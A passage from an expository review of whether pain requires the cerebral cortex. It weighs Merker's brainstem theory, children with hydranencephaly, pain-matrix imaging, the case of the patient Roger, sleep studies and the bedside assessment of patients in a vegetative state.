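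Pain suits the theory particularly well because it combines an urgent need, a place and a defensive action. Merker imagines an insect stinging a monkey that is reaching for a lever. The monkey pulls back its hand and starts to defend itself, perhaps before its frontal cortex has finished processing the sting. The cortex then evaluates how much the sting matters.

In Merker's view, the cortex enriches an experience that the brainstem already supports. Visual experience from the brainstem alone might be little more than spots of movement against a featureless background, and the cortex adds a detailed world of solid objects. In an ordinary adult, the brainstem's version would be too faint to notice, though the brainstem would still help to select what enters awareness. If this is right, a person without a cortex could feel pain without recognising its cause or dreading its return. Anand (2007),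 in *Consciousness, cortical function, and pain perception in nonverbal humans*, welcomed the theory because it gives doctors a reason to take pain seriously in patients whose cortex is damaged or immature.

Much of the theory could be true even if the brainstem felt nothing. Allen Gardner, another commentator, owned a robot vacuum cleaner that avoided obstacles, sought out dirt and returned to its charger when its battery ran low, all without consciousness. Merker replied that the robotics research Gardner relied on had deliberately avoided using a central model of the world, and suggested that a machine with the right kind of simulation would be conscious. His reply is consistent, but it assumes that the simulation is enough, which is the point in dispute. Behrendt accepted that the brainstem might simulate the world but thought the thalamus and cortex might have to take part for anyone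 to experience it.

### Evidence from brain surgery and epilepsy

Merker was developing a proposal by the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and the neurologist Herbert Jasper, whose 1954 book drew on 750 operations for epilepsy. They operated under local anaesthetic so they could talk to patients while removing large pieces of cortex. Patients lost particular abilities or kinds of information but remained conscious during the removal. Removing a whole hemisphere didn't abolish consciousness either.

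Penfield and Jasper also drew on evidence from absence seizures, in which a person stares blankly for a few seconds, usually without falling, and then carries on with no memory of the gap. The abnormal electrical activity starts in both hemispheres at once, which suggested a central source. Surgeons sometimes set off seizures by accident when they stimulated the cortex, but Penfield and Jasper never saw the full electrical pattern of an absence seizure begin this way. Researchers could produce that pattern in cats by stimulating the middle of the thalamus.

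This evidence supports a central role for the upper brainstem and the nearby thalamus, but it does not show that they can produce experience alone. Every patient who kept talking still had a good deal of cortex, and Penfield and Jasper themselves denied that the central system worked independently of the cortex. Later research showed that absence seizures can start in the cortex, though Merker notes that deeper structures take part in them.

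Daniel Collerton and Elaine Perry explained the operations differently. If consciousness depends on a network spread across the cortex and deeper structures, it could survive the loss of almost any one part. They added that damage to the superior colliculus usually impairs the ability to turn towards things without abolishing consciousness. Merker expects this, because other parts of the brain can also select targets, though less well.

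Merker had predicted that nothing new could enter awareness without the midbrain system. Two commentators then raised the case of a patient who could still detect lights in a visual field test, even though a tumour had apparently disconnected the superior colliculus from the thalamus and cortex. In response, Merker suggested that the midbrain might matter mainly when several things compete for attention. This revision concerns people who still have a cortex, so it leaves open whether the brainstem can support experience without one.

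### Children born without most of the cortex

Hydranencephaly offers a more direct test. In 1994 the Multi-Society Task Force, an American expert group, gave it as an example of the vegetative state. Aleman and Merker object that the group offered no evidence for this. Shewmon, Holmes and Byrne (1999), in *Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children*, assessed four children with little or no cortex and judged all four conscious. According to Sal-Sarria and colleagues, these children preferred certain music, responded to pain and distinguished people they knew from strangers.

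Four children are too few to show how common these abilities are. The judgment about the children's consciousness also rests on ordinary neurological examination criteria, which depend on how a patient responds. Merker, who relies heavily on the study, admits that these criteria are only rough proxies for consciousness.

Merker joined an online group for families and read over 26,000 of their emails. In October 2004, Merker spent a week in Florida with five of the families and filmed the children, who were between ten months and five years old. Bower reports in *Consciousness in the Raw* that each child was missing roughly 80% of the brain. They smiled and laughed, and they arched their backs and cried when upset. An adult they knew could lead them in play from a smile to giggling and then to laughter. Some children with the condition also kicked at trinkets hung in a frame, apparently because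 they had learned that kicking made a noise.

Some of these children have what look like absence seizures, and Merker considers these strong evidence that the children are conscious. In the Aleman and Merker survey, 60% of 101 caregivers said that their child drifted into blank, unresponsive spells, and most found it easy to tell when the child was "back". Aleman and Merker reason that because the child is awake throughout, what returns must be consciousness. But a child who responded without feeling anything would also seem to go away and come back when the responses stopped and restarted. At the time of the survey, nobody had studied these seizures in hydranencephaly with physiological recordings.

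The most extreme case dates from 1926, when the neurologist Eduard Gamper described a girl born without cerebral hemispheres, whose behaviour he had recorded on film. After her death, he found no nervous tissue above the thalamus, and even the thalamus had not been working. Yet she had smiled in a recognisably human way. Her case shows that the human brainstem can produce a smile without the cortex. It does not show that she was happy, and the smile is no evidence about how she experienced an injury.

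### What the caregivers saw

Aleman and Merker recruited the children's caregivers between March 2006 and May 2007 through online forums that had about 200 member families at the time. Their questionnaire was mainly about practical care, but 106 of its 408 questions concerned behaviour that might show whether the child was conscious. Of the yes-or-no questions, the one about pain drew the strongest agreement, with 96% of 92 respondents saying that their child felt it. But only 9% of 90 respondents had ever seen their child turn to, touch or rub a part that hurt.

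These answers are compatible. Caregivers recognised pain mainly from crying, which a child can do despite severe motor disability. To rub a sore foot, the child has to know where it hurts and be able to move a hand there. Only 26% of caregivers said their child reached for objects, so many of the children probably could not have touched a sore place even if they had felt where it was.

Motor disability may not be the whole explanation, because the question also counted turning towards the part that hurt. In the same survey, 86% of caregivers said that their child turned towards sounds, so most could make at least one movement of this kind. Perhaps some could not tell which part hurt. Hydranencephaly usually destroys most of the cortex that maps the body, and only 24% of caregivers thought their child was aware of their own body. Such a child might feel the unpleasantness of pain, its affective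 part, without much sense of where it was.

Poor sight could also contribute. Aleman and Merker suggest that people come to experience their bodies as solid objects partly by seeing them, and many of these children see badly. The survey can't separate these explanations, and its results would also be expected if the children cried reflexively and felt nothing. So neither the lack of rubbing nor the caregivers' confidence that the children feel pain is strong evidence of whether they do.

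The survey may give too favourable a picture because of how it found its participants. Families who join a support group and volunteer for a long questionnaire may have more responsive children than other families, or may give them more attention. Aleman and Merker saw no reason to think the sample was unrepresentative, but they acknowledged that they did not know the details of each child's brain damage beyond the diagnosis. Some of the children may have had more cortex than others, and 29 had died before their caregivers took part.

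Aleman and Merker also argue that the home is the best place to see what these children can do. Caregivers gave 75 written answers about how the child reacted to strangers, and 60% of these described the child becoming still, withdrawn or upset. A doctor who meets such a child only during a medical emergency could easily miss abilities that the family sees every day. One woman with hydranencephaly who lived in an institution seemed to be in a vegetative state, perhaps because she lacked stimulation or because her brain damage was more severe. Selective recruitment could therefore have inflated the percentages, though it can't explain why some children are responsive at all.

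Caregivers might read feelings into reflexes, but Aleman and Merker argue that the caregivers' answers don't look like wishful thinking. Parents would presumably be glad to see a child rub a sore knee, yet nearly all said they never had. 74% said their child didn't give hugs or kisses, and 87% had never seen the child look around an obstacle.

This restraint is a reason to trust what caregivers reported about behaviour. It gives less support to their belief that the child felt pain, because a parent can describe a cry accurately and still be wrong about whether the child felt anything.

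### Could the remaining cortex explain it?

Several commentators on Merker's article asked whether the children were relying on whatever cortex they had left. The psychologist Anton Coenen thought this might explain any experience they had. Merker replied that the surviving tissue is often scarred or cut off from the thalamus, and that the children's senses do not match the tissue that remains. Hydranencephaly often spares some visual cortex at the back of the head but rarely any auditory cortex, so children who depended on what was left should see better than they hear, and by Merker's account they do not.

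Caregivers of children with hydranencephaly reported hearing more often than sight. In the survey, 93% said without qualification that their child could hear, and none said that the child could not. Only 31% said without qualification that their child could see, while 39% answered "sometimes" and 30% said no. Differences in the pathways below the cortex explain this pattern well. The hearing pathway through the brainstem is usually intact, but the optic nerve is often damaged because the arteries that supply it are the ones that fail in hydranencephaly.

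This is a good argument that the children hear with the brainstem, but it doesn't settle whether any pain they feel also comes from the brainstem. Surviving cortex along the midline can extend into the inner surface of the frontal lobes, close to the cingulate cortex, which contributes to the unpleasantness of pain in healthy people. A child could respond to a voice through the brainstem while some remaining cortex contributed to pain. Remaining cortex can't explain the smile of Gamper's patient, but it could still contribute to pain in other children.

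Collerton and Perry proposed testing more directly whether signs of consciousness vary with the amount of cortex left. If they do not, Merker's case is stronger. The survey did not make that comparison because it relied on each child's diagnosis. Merker agreed that spared cortex might contribute something and called for systematic studies, including of children with no cortex.

### Brainstem programmes or feelings?

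Even if the cortex plays no part in these children's crying, critics can still argue that the brainstem produces smiles and cries automatically. Nigel Pedersen, a reader of the blog post *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?*, pointed out that babies with anencephaly, who are born without most of the brain above the brainstem, smile, cry, startle and reject unpleasant food. He thought they were clearly not conscious. Behrendt made a similar objection about hydranencephaly, preferring to treat signs of pleasure or excitement as behaviour patterns triggered by suitable stimuli.

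The pain researcher Marshall Devor was more sympathetic to the idea that pain arises below the cortex, but he accepted that organised responses to injury prove only that the nervous system has registered the stimulus and produced useful movements. Merker agreed that responsiveness is not consciousness, since plants and thermostats also respond to their surroundings.

Merker puts more weight on how varied the children's behaviour is and how well it fits the situation. The children treat their families differently from strangers, build up excitement in play and seem to expect familiar events. A single fixed reflex is unlikely to explain all this. But learning and context can shape a response without producing a feeling, as the spinal rats may illustrate. The behaviour therefore makes consciousness more plausible but does not establish it.

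The cognitive scientists Sam Doesburg and Lawrence Ward pointed to the box jellyfish, which Merker considers unconscious. It has no central brain, yet it hunts, mates and avoids obstacles. If it can do all this without experience, they argued, perhaps a child without a cortex can also behave as it does without experience. Merker answered that behaviour alone can never settle the matter and that the question is whether a working mechanism of consciousness is present. But then the children's behaviour is evidence of experience only if his theory is right that the brainstem is such a mechanism.

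Critics also pointed to blindsight. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can point to or identify things they say they cannot see, apparently with help from the superior colliculus. If the colliculus can guide behaviour without conscious sight in them, it might do the same in a child with hydranencephaly. Merker replied by citing GY, a much-studied patient who had long said that he was aware of "something" in his blind area but that it was not like seeing. When researchers asked him to match it to artificial images shown in his good visual field, the match was distinctly visual.

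GY's case weakens the objection because it suggests that people may deny having a visual experience because it differs from ordinary sight. It does not show that the colliculus produced the experience, since much of GY's cortex was intact. Researchers also cannot ask a child with hydranencephaly to make a similar comparison.

The philosopher Smith argued that these children have experiences but lack the ordinary ability to use them in thinking. The 2025 review *Methodological issues in consciousness research* takes no position on this argument but calls it a "cold case", because other researchers have given it little or no attention.

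### Adults who lose their cortex

Adults who suffer massive damage to both sides of the cortex usually end up in a vegetative state, which seems to count against the idea that the brainstem can support experience. Merker argues that the damage also disrupts the brainstem, which has received signals from the cortex throughout life. The brainstem may therefore be working badly even if it looks healthy on a scan.

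An experiment James Sprague published in 1966 shows how this can happen. Sprague removed the visual areas at the back of one hemisphere in cats, which then ignored everything in the opposite half of their visual field. After he also removed the superior colliculus on the other side of the brain, the cats could again turn towards moving objects there and approach them, though they still could not tell patterns apart. The first operation had left the colliculus on the damaged side without its usual input from the cortex and under too much inhibition. The second operation relieved some of that inhibition.

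The same principle might explain why children with hydranencephaly do better than adults who lose their cortex. The children's cortex dies before birth, so the brainstem matures without ever coming to depend on it. This remains a hypothesis, because Sprague restored a cat's ability to orient itself, not a person's consciousness. Rats behave coherently even when they lose the cortex as adults, so the age of loss can't be the whole explanation across species. Human adults may depend more on the cortex than rats do.

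People who think experience requires the cortex explain the adults' condition more simply, as the loss of the part of the brain that made them conscious. On that view, the children either respond without feeling or feel something because some tissue survived. Merker thinks pain makes this view hard to apply confidently at the bedside. When a hard pinch makes a comatose patient open their eyes for the first time, the doctor may change the diagnosis from coma to vegetative state. The eyes may have opened by reflex, or the pain may have made the patient briefly conscious.

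## What the cortex contributes in people who can report

A comatose patient who opens their eyes at a hard pinch can't say whether it hurt, but healthy adults can, and so can many people who have lost part of the cortex to a stroke, an infection or surgery. Researchers can compare what the cortex does in these people with what they feel. The cortical regions that respond most reliably to painful stimuli also respond to many harmless ones. One man who had lost most of the regions linked to suffering still found pain unbearable.

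### The "pain matrix"

A brief painful stimulus raises activity in the thalamus, the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex, and the primary and secondary somatosensory cortices. Many researchers took this "pain matrix" to be the brain's signature of pain because it responds consistently when people are in pain, and often more strongly when the pain is worse. According to *Spatial Patterns of Brain Activity Preferentially Reflecting Transient Pain and Stimulus Intensity*, some concluded from such activity that minimally conscious patients can feel pain.

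Working back from brain activity to an experience in this way is called reverse inference. It is reliable only if the activity rarely occurs without the experience. André Mouraux, Gian Domenico Iannetti and their colleagues have challenged it by looking for other things that activate the same regions. In *A multisensory investigation of the functional significance of the “pain matrix”* (2011), they found that harmless touches, sounds and flashes also produced most of the response seen after a single painful stimulus. This shared part depended on the stimulus's salience, or how much it stood out, and not on the kind of sensation. The small remainder was specific to stimuli on the body.

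Brain scans are slow and blur neighbouring areas together, so they could have missed a patch of cortex specific to pain. The insula was the obvious candidate. Liberati, Klöcker and colleagues (2016), in *Nociceptive Local Field Potentials Recorded from the Human Insula*, recorded from 47 sites inside the insulas of six people with epilepsy, whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. The patients received four kinds of stimulus, each lasting 50 milliseconds: a laser pulse that heated the back of the hand to 62.5°C, a vibration on a fingertip, a loud tone and a bright flash. They rated all four as about equally intense, but only the laser hurt.

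All four kinds of stimulus produced the same large, two-peaked wave at the same places in the insula. The first peak came about 184 milliseconds after the laser pulse and 113 after the vibration. Liberati and colleagues attributed this gap to the slower nerve fibres that carry nociceptive signals. They used a statistical method to split the waves into sources. Sources common to all four stimuli accounted for 88% of the first peak of the laser response and 95% of the second, and no source was specific to the laser.

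An electrode of this kind picks up the combined activity of many cells, so some of them could be pain-specific. Recordings from single cells in monkeys suggest that such cells are very rare in the insula. The experiment also used only brief stimuli, whereas another team had found that blood flow at the back of the insula rises and falls with pain that lasts much longer. Liberati and colleagues accept that finding but suggest that it could reflect the insula's role in monitoring the body or adjusting things like heart rate.

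### An active matrix without pain

People born unable to feel pain provide a more direct test. *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals* (Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues, 2016) describes two people with mutations that disable a sodium channel in the nerve cells that detect damage. They feel touch normally but never pain. The researchers jabbed the back of the hand 24 times with a tip 0.2 millimetres wide, both in these two people and in four healthy people of similar age. Both groups rated the strength of the sensation at about 4.5 out of 10. The healthy people rated the pain at 3.2 on average, while the other two felt none. The matrix was active in everyone, and the researchers found no significant difference in its activity between the groups.

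With only two people in one group, the study could easily have missed a difference. But its main point requires only that the matrix was clearly active in two people who felt no pain. In Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain*, the neuroscientist Tor Wager objected that the researchers had not isolated the activity related to pain in the healthy group. He said they should have made the stimulus gradually more painful and compared how brain activity changed in each group. He thinks the regions may not be specific to pain but that certain patterns of activity across them are.

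Wager's group has since found some support for this. Kwon, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent and selective representations of pain*, combined scans of 540 people from 36 studies of pain, pleasant things such as rewards, unpleasant things other than pain, and mental control. Pain activated the insula more widely than the other three did. A computer program trained on activity patterns from the other studies recognised a pain scan about 75% of the time, against 25% for guessing. About 5% of the insula (320 of 6,012 small cubes of tissue), towards the middle and back, responded to pain and showed evidence of not responding to the rest. Another 120 cubes, near the front, responded to all four. The pain-selective areas replicated in scans of a further 608 people.

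However, none of the comparison tasks in this analysis involved harmless stimulation of the body. The pain-selective areas might therefore also respond to a strong vibration or a firm touch, as with the small body-specific response that Mouraux and colleagues found. Another possible pain-selective area is the parietal operculum, a fold of cortex next to the insula. *The parietal operculum preferentially encodes heat pain and not salience* found that activity there follows heat pain rather than how much a stimulus stands out.

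Researchers may well find a reliable sign of pain in healthy adults, but that sign, like scores on pain scales, might not track felt pain in a badly damaged brain. At a minimum, tests on patients need harmless stimuli for comparison, so de Tommaso, Navarro and colleagues (2015), in *Cortical responses to salient nociceptive and not nociceptive stimuli*, gave unresponsive patients sounds, flashes and mild electric pulses as well as painful laser pulses.

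### Pain that people don't mind

If a region matters for pain, damage to it should change what people feel. In 1928 Schilder and Stengel described a patient who could tell sharp from dull all over the body but seemed indifferent to painful stimuli, did not recognise what was unpleasant about them and had self-inflicted injuries. They called the condition asymbolia for pain. People who have it recognise that a stimulus is painful but do not mind it. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, doctors have reported only about 30 cases.

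In 1965 the neurologist Norman Geschwind proposed that damage to the back of the insula might cut the secondary somatosensory area off from the amygdala, so that the person still registers the stimulus but has no emotional reaction to it. In 1988 Berthier and colleagues described six such patients, all after strokes, who could identify a painful stimulus as painful but reacted to it remarkably little.

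Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, doubt that insula damage was the cause. The six patients had damage on only one side of the brain, often extending beyond the insula, and Berthier's team tested them soon after their strokes. No later study has reproduced the finding. Some people with damage to the same area instead develop severe pain, even though nothing is wrong with the part of the body that hurts.

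Asymbolia still matters for patients who cannot speak, because it is the reverse of a spinal injury. A person with a severed cord withdraws a foot without feeling anything, whereas a person with asymbolia feels something but hardly reacts. Whether that sensation is pain depends on the definition. The IASP defines pain as unpleasant, which excludes a sensation that is not at all unpleasant. A doctor might then be right that a calm patient is not suffering but wrong to conclude that the patient felt nothing.

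Surgeons have also tried to produce something like asymbolia. Starting in the 1950s and 1960s, they destroyed small parts of the anterior cingulate cortex in people with untreatable chronic pain. Most patients still felt pain but seemed less distressed by it. These early studies had poor controls and did not measure responses to a standard painful stimulus. In a later study, most patients reported only mild improvement after a year and still had significant pain, although they dwelt on it less. Only two studies have tested a patient with hot or cold stimuli after this operation, and in both the patient rated the stimuli as more intense and more unpleasant than before.

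Like the prefrontal operations, damage to this region seems to reduce worrying about pain more than it reduces how much a fresh injury hurts. So patients with extensive brain damage may be unable to worry about pain but could still find it unpleasant.

### Roger

The patients described so far had damage to one side of the brain or to a small area on both. A man known as Roger lost far more at 28, when herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection, destroyed 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex and all of his amygdala, on both sides. Jones, Batalle and colleagues (2025), in *Differential maturation of the brain networks*, link all three regions to the affective side of pain. If pain could not be unpleasant without these regions, Roger should not have found it unpleasant.

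Feinstein and colleagues tested Roger at the age of 55. On four days he put a hand into circulating water at 0°C, each time after doing the same with water at 33°C. A curtain hid the tank, and nobody told him which temperature to expect. He used a slider to rate the pain from moment to moment, rating its intensity on two of the days and its unpleasantness on the other two. To explain the difference, the researchers compared intensity to a radio's volume and unpleasantness to how annoying the radio is. They repeated the instructions every 30 seconds because his memory was so poor.

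He clearly understood the distinction. When asked for something painful that did not bother him, he said that pricking his finger for his diabetes tests hurt, but he had to do it.

Roger's pain ratings in the icy water reached the top of the scale on three of the four days and 8.7 out of 10 on the other. His ratings of unpleasantness rose as high as those of intensity and tended to peak sooner. In the warm water, his ratings stayed near zero. In the icy water, he grimaced about as strongly as healthy men do, his heart rate rose, and he shouted, at one point saying he wanted his hand out. He kept his hand in the icy water for 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men.

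Feinstein and colleagues suggest that the missing regions normally help to restrain pain, and that Roger felt too much of it without them. His loud reactions fit that idea, but the evidence that his pain was unusually strong is weaker than the evidence that he felt pain at all. The healthy men he was compared with were 29 years old on average, and the researchers call for a better-matched comparison.

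The researchers could not establish which parts of Roger's brain produced his pain, because he moved too much when they tried to scan him during painful stimulation. His brainstem and thalamus were largely intact, as were both primary somatosensory areas, the left secondary somatosensory area and some cortex next to the missing cingulate. A fragment of the left insula survived, but an earlier study had found it cut off from the rest of the brain. Another patient, who had lost the whole insula on both sides, reportedly still felt pain.

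Roger's brain also had 27 years to reorganise before the test. Feinstein and colleagues reply that if other regions could take over, the lost ones were never strictly necessary. They are right, but this doesn't show that a person would feel pain a few weeks after similar damage, before the brain has had time to adapt. Many families and doctors have to make decisions about unresponsive patients in those first weeks.

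Scientific American's *Self-Awareness with a Simple Brain* presents Roger alongside children with hydranencephaly as evidence that some forms of consciousness may not require an intact cerebrum. Roger kept most of his cortex, spoke fluently and had normal intelligence. His case is strong evidence against any theory that locates suffering in the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex or the amygdala, but it does not show that anyone can suffer without a cortex.

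### Stimulating the cortex

If pain arises in a particular part of the cortex, stimulating that part with an electric current should cause pain. Penfield and his colleagues used such currents during surgery to map the areas for touch and movement, but they did not find a centre for pain. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* cites a later series of 4,160 stimulations at many places in the cortex, of which 60 (about 1.4%) caused pain.

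Those few responses come from a small area. According to *The Perception and Endogenous Modulation of Pain*, stimulating the primary somatosensory area causes tingling or feelings of warmth or cold but not pain, while stimulating the back two-thirds of the insula can cause pain that patients describe as burning, stinging or cramping. *The Role of the Insular Cortex in Pain* identifies the secondary somatosensory area as the only other part of the cortex where stimulation is known to cause pain. Even in the insula, stimulation is at least as likely to cause harmless tingling or warmth as pain. Liberati and colleagues note that the most vivid pain seems to come mainly from tissue that also causes the patient's seizures, and that pain is an uncommon symptom of seizures in the insula.

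So activity that begins in the cortex can cause pain when nothing is happening to the skin. The pain may not arise at the electrode, because the current also affects whatever the stimulated cells connect to, including the thalamus. Stimulation rarely causes pain, perhaps because pain requires many regions to be active together, which a small current seldom achieves. Or pain might depend on structures deep in the brain, such as the periaqueductal grey, that a current in the cortex seldom affects enough.

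### Painful stimuli during sleep

Sleep lets researchers study the same brain with and without a response to the same stimulus. For *Laser evoked responses to painful stimulation persist during sleep* (2008), Bastuji, Perchet and colleagues fired laser pulses at the hands of 12 healthy people throughout the night while recording from 32 scalp electrodes. The cortex responded in every stage of sleep, although usually more weakly than in waking. Earlier reports had suggested that the sleeping cortex does not respond to noxious stimuli. In 11% of trials, the sleepers moved without waking up.

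The early part of the response was therefore a poor predictor of whether the sleeper would stir. A later wave, between 450 and 650 milliseconds after the pulse, was larger when an arousal followed. Bastuji and colleagues compare it to the P3, a wave associated in waking people with consciously noticing something and storing it in memory.

*Filtering the reality* describes recordings from inside the brain, in the parietal operculum, the back of the insula and the middle of the cingulate cortex. In primates, these three areas together receive 95% of the signals that the spinothalamic tract sends to the cortex. In light sleep, the response was weaker than during wakefulness in all three areas, by a similar amount. In rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when most vivid dreams occur, the operculum and insula responded as much as in light sleep, but the response in the cingulate cortex fell sharply,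 and in half of the people it could not be distinguished from background noise. During REM sleep, the brain apparently kept analysing the stimulus while the processes that make a person turn towards or away from a threat shut down.

Brain activity before a stimulus also affects whether a sleeper stirs. In *Intracortical Functional Connectivity Predicts Arousal to Noxious Stimuli during Sleep in Humans*, Bastuji, Cadic-Melchior and colleagues (2021) measured activity in 14 people with epilepsy during the five seconds before each laser pulse. The pulse was more likely to cause an arousal when the back of the insula was already working in step with other cortical and limbic areas. In *Functional connectivity between medial pulvinar and cortical networks*, Bastuji, Cadic-Melchior and colleagues (2023) found the same when the cortex was working in step with part of the thalamus. A noxious signal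 evidently has more effect when the regions it reaches are already exchanging information.

The brainstem may control some of this. *At the Intersection of Pain and Sleep* names the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem nucleus that supplies much of the brain with noradrenaline, as a possible cause of arousal by noxious stimuli. A change there could increase the exchange between cortical regions and wake the sleeper at the same time.

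None of these studies establishes what the sleepers felt. An arousal is a change in brain state, not a report of pain, and participants in the 2008 study answered the questionnaires in the morning, when they could have forgotten a brief pain. Roger, who needed reminding of his instructions every 30 seconds, shouted about his pain at the time but might well not have reported it on a questionnaire the next morning.

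### Theories that make the cortex necessary

The sleep results fit global workspace theory particularly well. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in the 1980s, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others later developed it into a theory of the brain. According to the theory, many specialised processes work in parallel without any experience. Information becomes conscious when it enters a network that links distant parts of the cortex, especially the frontal and parietal lobes, which makes it available for memory, speech and planning at once. On this theory, the early response in the insula is only nociception, and the person feels pain when the signal spreads widely enough.

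Other theories also require the cortex, but less of it. Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory holds that an experience needs only feedback between sensory areas, even if the information never reaches the frontal lobes. The neuroscientist Bud Craig gave the front of the insula a central role in conscious feeling. Roger's case is hard to reconcile with any version of Craig's view in which feeling requires the insula. It is compatible with global workspace theory, which requires a network but not the particular parts of it that Roger lost.

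Alternatively, the cortex may shape an experience produced lower in the brain, as in Merker's theory of the upper brainstem. This view also explains much of the evidence. If the cortex evaluates how much attention a pain deserves and selects a response, it should respond to anything salient, as it does. Losing some of the cortex should leave pain in place but change how people cope with it. Roger's outbursts would then be pain without the restraint the cortex normally provides.

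Studies of people who can report pain may never settle which of these readings is right, because every report, spoken or made by moving a slider, depends on the cortex. Researchers who look for the brain activity that accompanies reported pain will therefore find cortical activity whether the cortex creates the feeling or only makes it possible to report it. A defender of global workspace theory can answer that a pain that cannot affect memory, speech or deliberate action leaves no usable evidence. This justifies caution about believing in such pain, but it is a weak reason to deny it in a patient who may have lost those abilities.

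Suppose a person's cortex survives only as islands, and pressure on a nail bed activates one of them, in the somatosensory cortex, but the activity spreads no further. Global workspace theory implies that this person feels nothing, however strong the local response, and that pain could return only if the island reconnected with distant regions. Recurrent processing theory, by contrast, allows for a bare sensation if the island contains enough areas to send signals back and forth.

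If the feeling of pain arises below the cortex, the island of responsive cortex is a poor guide to whether the person is in pain. The state of the brainstem and thalamus matters far more, and a patient whose cortex does not respond at all might still suffer. Damage to the regions that normally restrain pain could even make it worse. But a healthy-looking brainstem would not guarantee pain either, since an adult brainstem that has suddenly lost its input from the cortex may be working badly.

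## Adults in a vegetative state

After a severe brain injury, some adults open their eyes but show no sign of knowing where they are or who is with them. Their brainstem works but much of their cortex does not, so theories that place pain in the cortex and theories that place it lower in the brain lead to opposite conclusions about whether these patients feel pain. They usually move when a doctor presses hard on a fingernail. A patient who reaches across to the pressed hand is diagnosed as minimally conscious, but pulling the hand back is not enough for that diagnosis.

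### What the injury destroys and what it spares

Most cases follow a blow to the head or a period without enough oxygen, for example during a cardiac arrest. The cortex is severely damaged, but the hypothalamus and lower brainstem still control breathing, heartbeat and blood pressure (Schiff, 2026, *Vegetative State and Minimally Conscious State*). The brainstem's arousal system also survives, so the eyes open for part of each day, although the brain does not show the activity patterns of normal sleep and waking. Patients may yawn, chew, swallow and occasionally groan, and some seem to smile or frown.

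Wade and Hanrahan report that after death, the brains of these patients show torn nerve fibres throughout if the cause was physical trauma. If it was a metabolic injury such as lack of oxygen, large numbers of nerve cells have died. The thalamus is usually damaged too, including the part that passes bodily sensation on to the cortex. According to *Activation of a residual cortical network during painful stimulation*, living patients lose the most metabolic activity in the frontal and parietal association areas, which combine information from other regions. They lose the least in the brainstem, the back of the hypothalamus and the base of the forebrain.

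Doctors cannot diagnose a vegetative state from a brain scan. Pistoia, Sacco and colleagues (2016) point out in *Disorders of Consciousness* that the injuries vary greatly, and that neither the amount nor the location of the damage reliably predicts how far consciousness is impaired. Scans do help to find treatable problems, but to make the diagnosis, doctors examine the patient repeatedly for any behaviour that a reflex can't explain. If they find none, they diagnose a vegetative state.

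Doctors therefore infer a vegetative state from the absence of signs of awareness. A patient might be aware but unable to understand speech, too stiff or weak to move, or drowsy during the examination. Schiff advises up to five examinations and notes that doctors have mistaken severe Parkinson's disease for a vegetative state. Pistoia and colleagues cite a misdiagnosis rate of around 40%. Wade and Hanrahan reject that figure because responsiveness naturally varies, so two examiners who disagree may have seen the patient at different times. In either case, a single examination is a poor basis for judging what a patient can feel.

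### Posturing, withdrawal and localisation

The standard examination is the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, which has 23 items in six groups covering hearing, vision, movement, speech, communication and arousal. The guide *Coma Recovery Scale* (2020) explains that the lowest item in each group is a reflex and the highest requires thought. A clear sign of awareness in any one group is enough to diagnose a minimally conscious state.

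*Coma Recovery Scale-Revised* (Giacino, Bodien and Chatelle, 2020) gives instructions for testing the response to a noxious stimulus. The examiner straightens the patient's arms and legs and presses the ridge of a pencil into the cuticle of one nail on each limb. A patient who does not move scores 0 on the movement scale. Slow, stereotyped bending or stretching of the limbs immediately after the press is abnormal posturing and scores 1. If at least one limb bends by itself and moves away from the pencil, the patient scores 2 for flexion withdrawal.

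In a separate test for localisation, the examiner squeezes a finger or toe for at least five seconds, twice on each side of the body. To score 3, the patient must use a different limb to find and touch the squeezed spot or the examiner's hand on at least two of the four trials. A score of 3 means that the patient is minimally conscious, even if every other response is a reflex. Patients who posture or withdraw, and show no sign of consciousness elsewhere on the scale, are still classed as vegetative.

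The line falls there because the two movements require different things of the nervous system. Connections within the spinal cord are enough to pull back a hurt hand. To bring the other hand to the hurt one, the nervous system must locate the stimulus, choose an untouched limb and guide it there. In people, that kind of reaching depends heavily on the cortex.

Localisation of a painful stimulus is good evidence that some cortex is working, but weaker evidence that the patient is aware. Decerebrate rats can apparently lick an injured paw. Wade and Hanrahan quote the neurologist Lionel Naccache's warning that behaviour driven by the cortex is not specific to conscious states. They also cite British guidelines that list following an object with the eyes as an automatic behaviour, although the same behaviour is enough to move a patient out of the vegetative category on the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised.

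It is also uncertain whether withdrawal from pain is always a reflex in patients diagnosed as vegetative. *A twitch of consciousness* lists normal flexion in response to pain among the movements that may or may not be voluntary, because convincing evidence is lacking. Schiff counts "purposeful withdrawal" from painful stimuli as a sign of minimal consciousness, but the scale's withdrawal item does not require the examiner to judge whether the movement had a purpose. Examiners have no agreed way to tell a purposeful withdrawal from a reflex.

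Failing to localise a painful stimulus is weak evidence that a patient is unaware, because localising requires a working arm. Sangare, Munoz-Musat and colleagues (2024), in *Pain anticipation is a new behavioural sign of minimally conscious state*, examined 28 minimally conscious patients, and only 16 localised the stimulus or scored higher on the movement scale. The other 12 were classed as minimally conscious because of other signs, such as holding their gaze on an object.

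Sangare and colleagues also tested whether patients would learn to withdraw before a harmful stimulus arrived. They gently touched a patient's middle finger for about two seconds, paused, and then pressed hard on the nail. After up to three rounds, some patients pulled the hand away at the gentle touch, before the press. If a patient did not, the researchers repeated the test without the pause. Of the 28 minimally conscious patients, 18 anticipated the press in one version or the other, compared with 1 of 24 vegetative patients, who did so only without the pause.

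Patients who only withdraw seldom learn, within a few trials, that a touch means a press is coming. Sangare and colleagues interpret this anticipation as a sign that the cortex is influencing behaviour, not as proof of consciousness. It did not predict which patients would recover consciousness within six months.

### What scans show during a noxious stimulus

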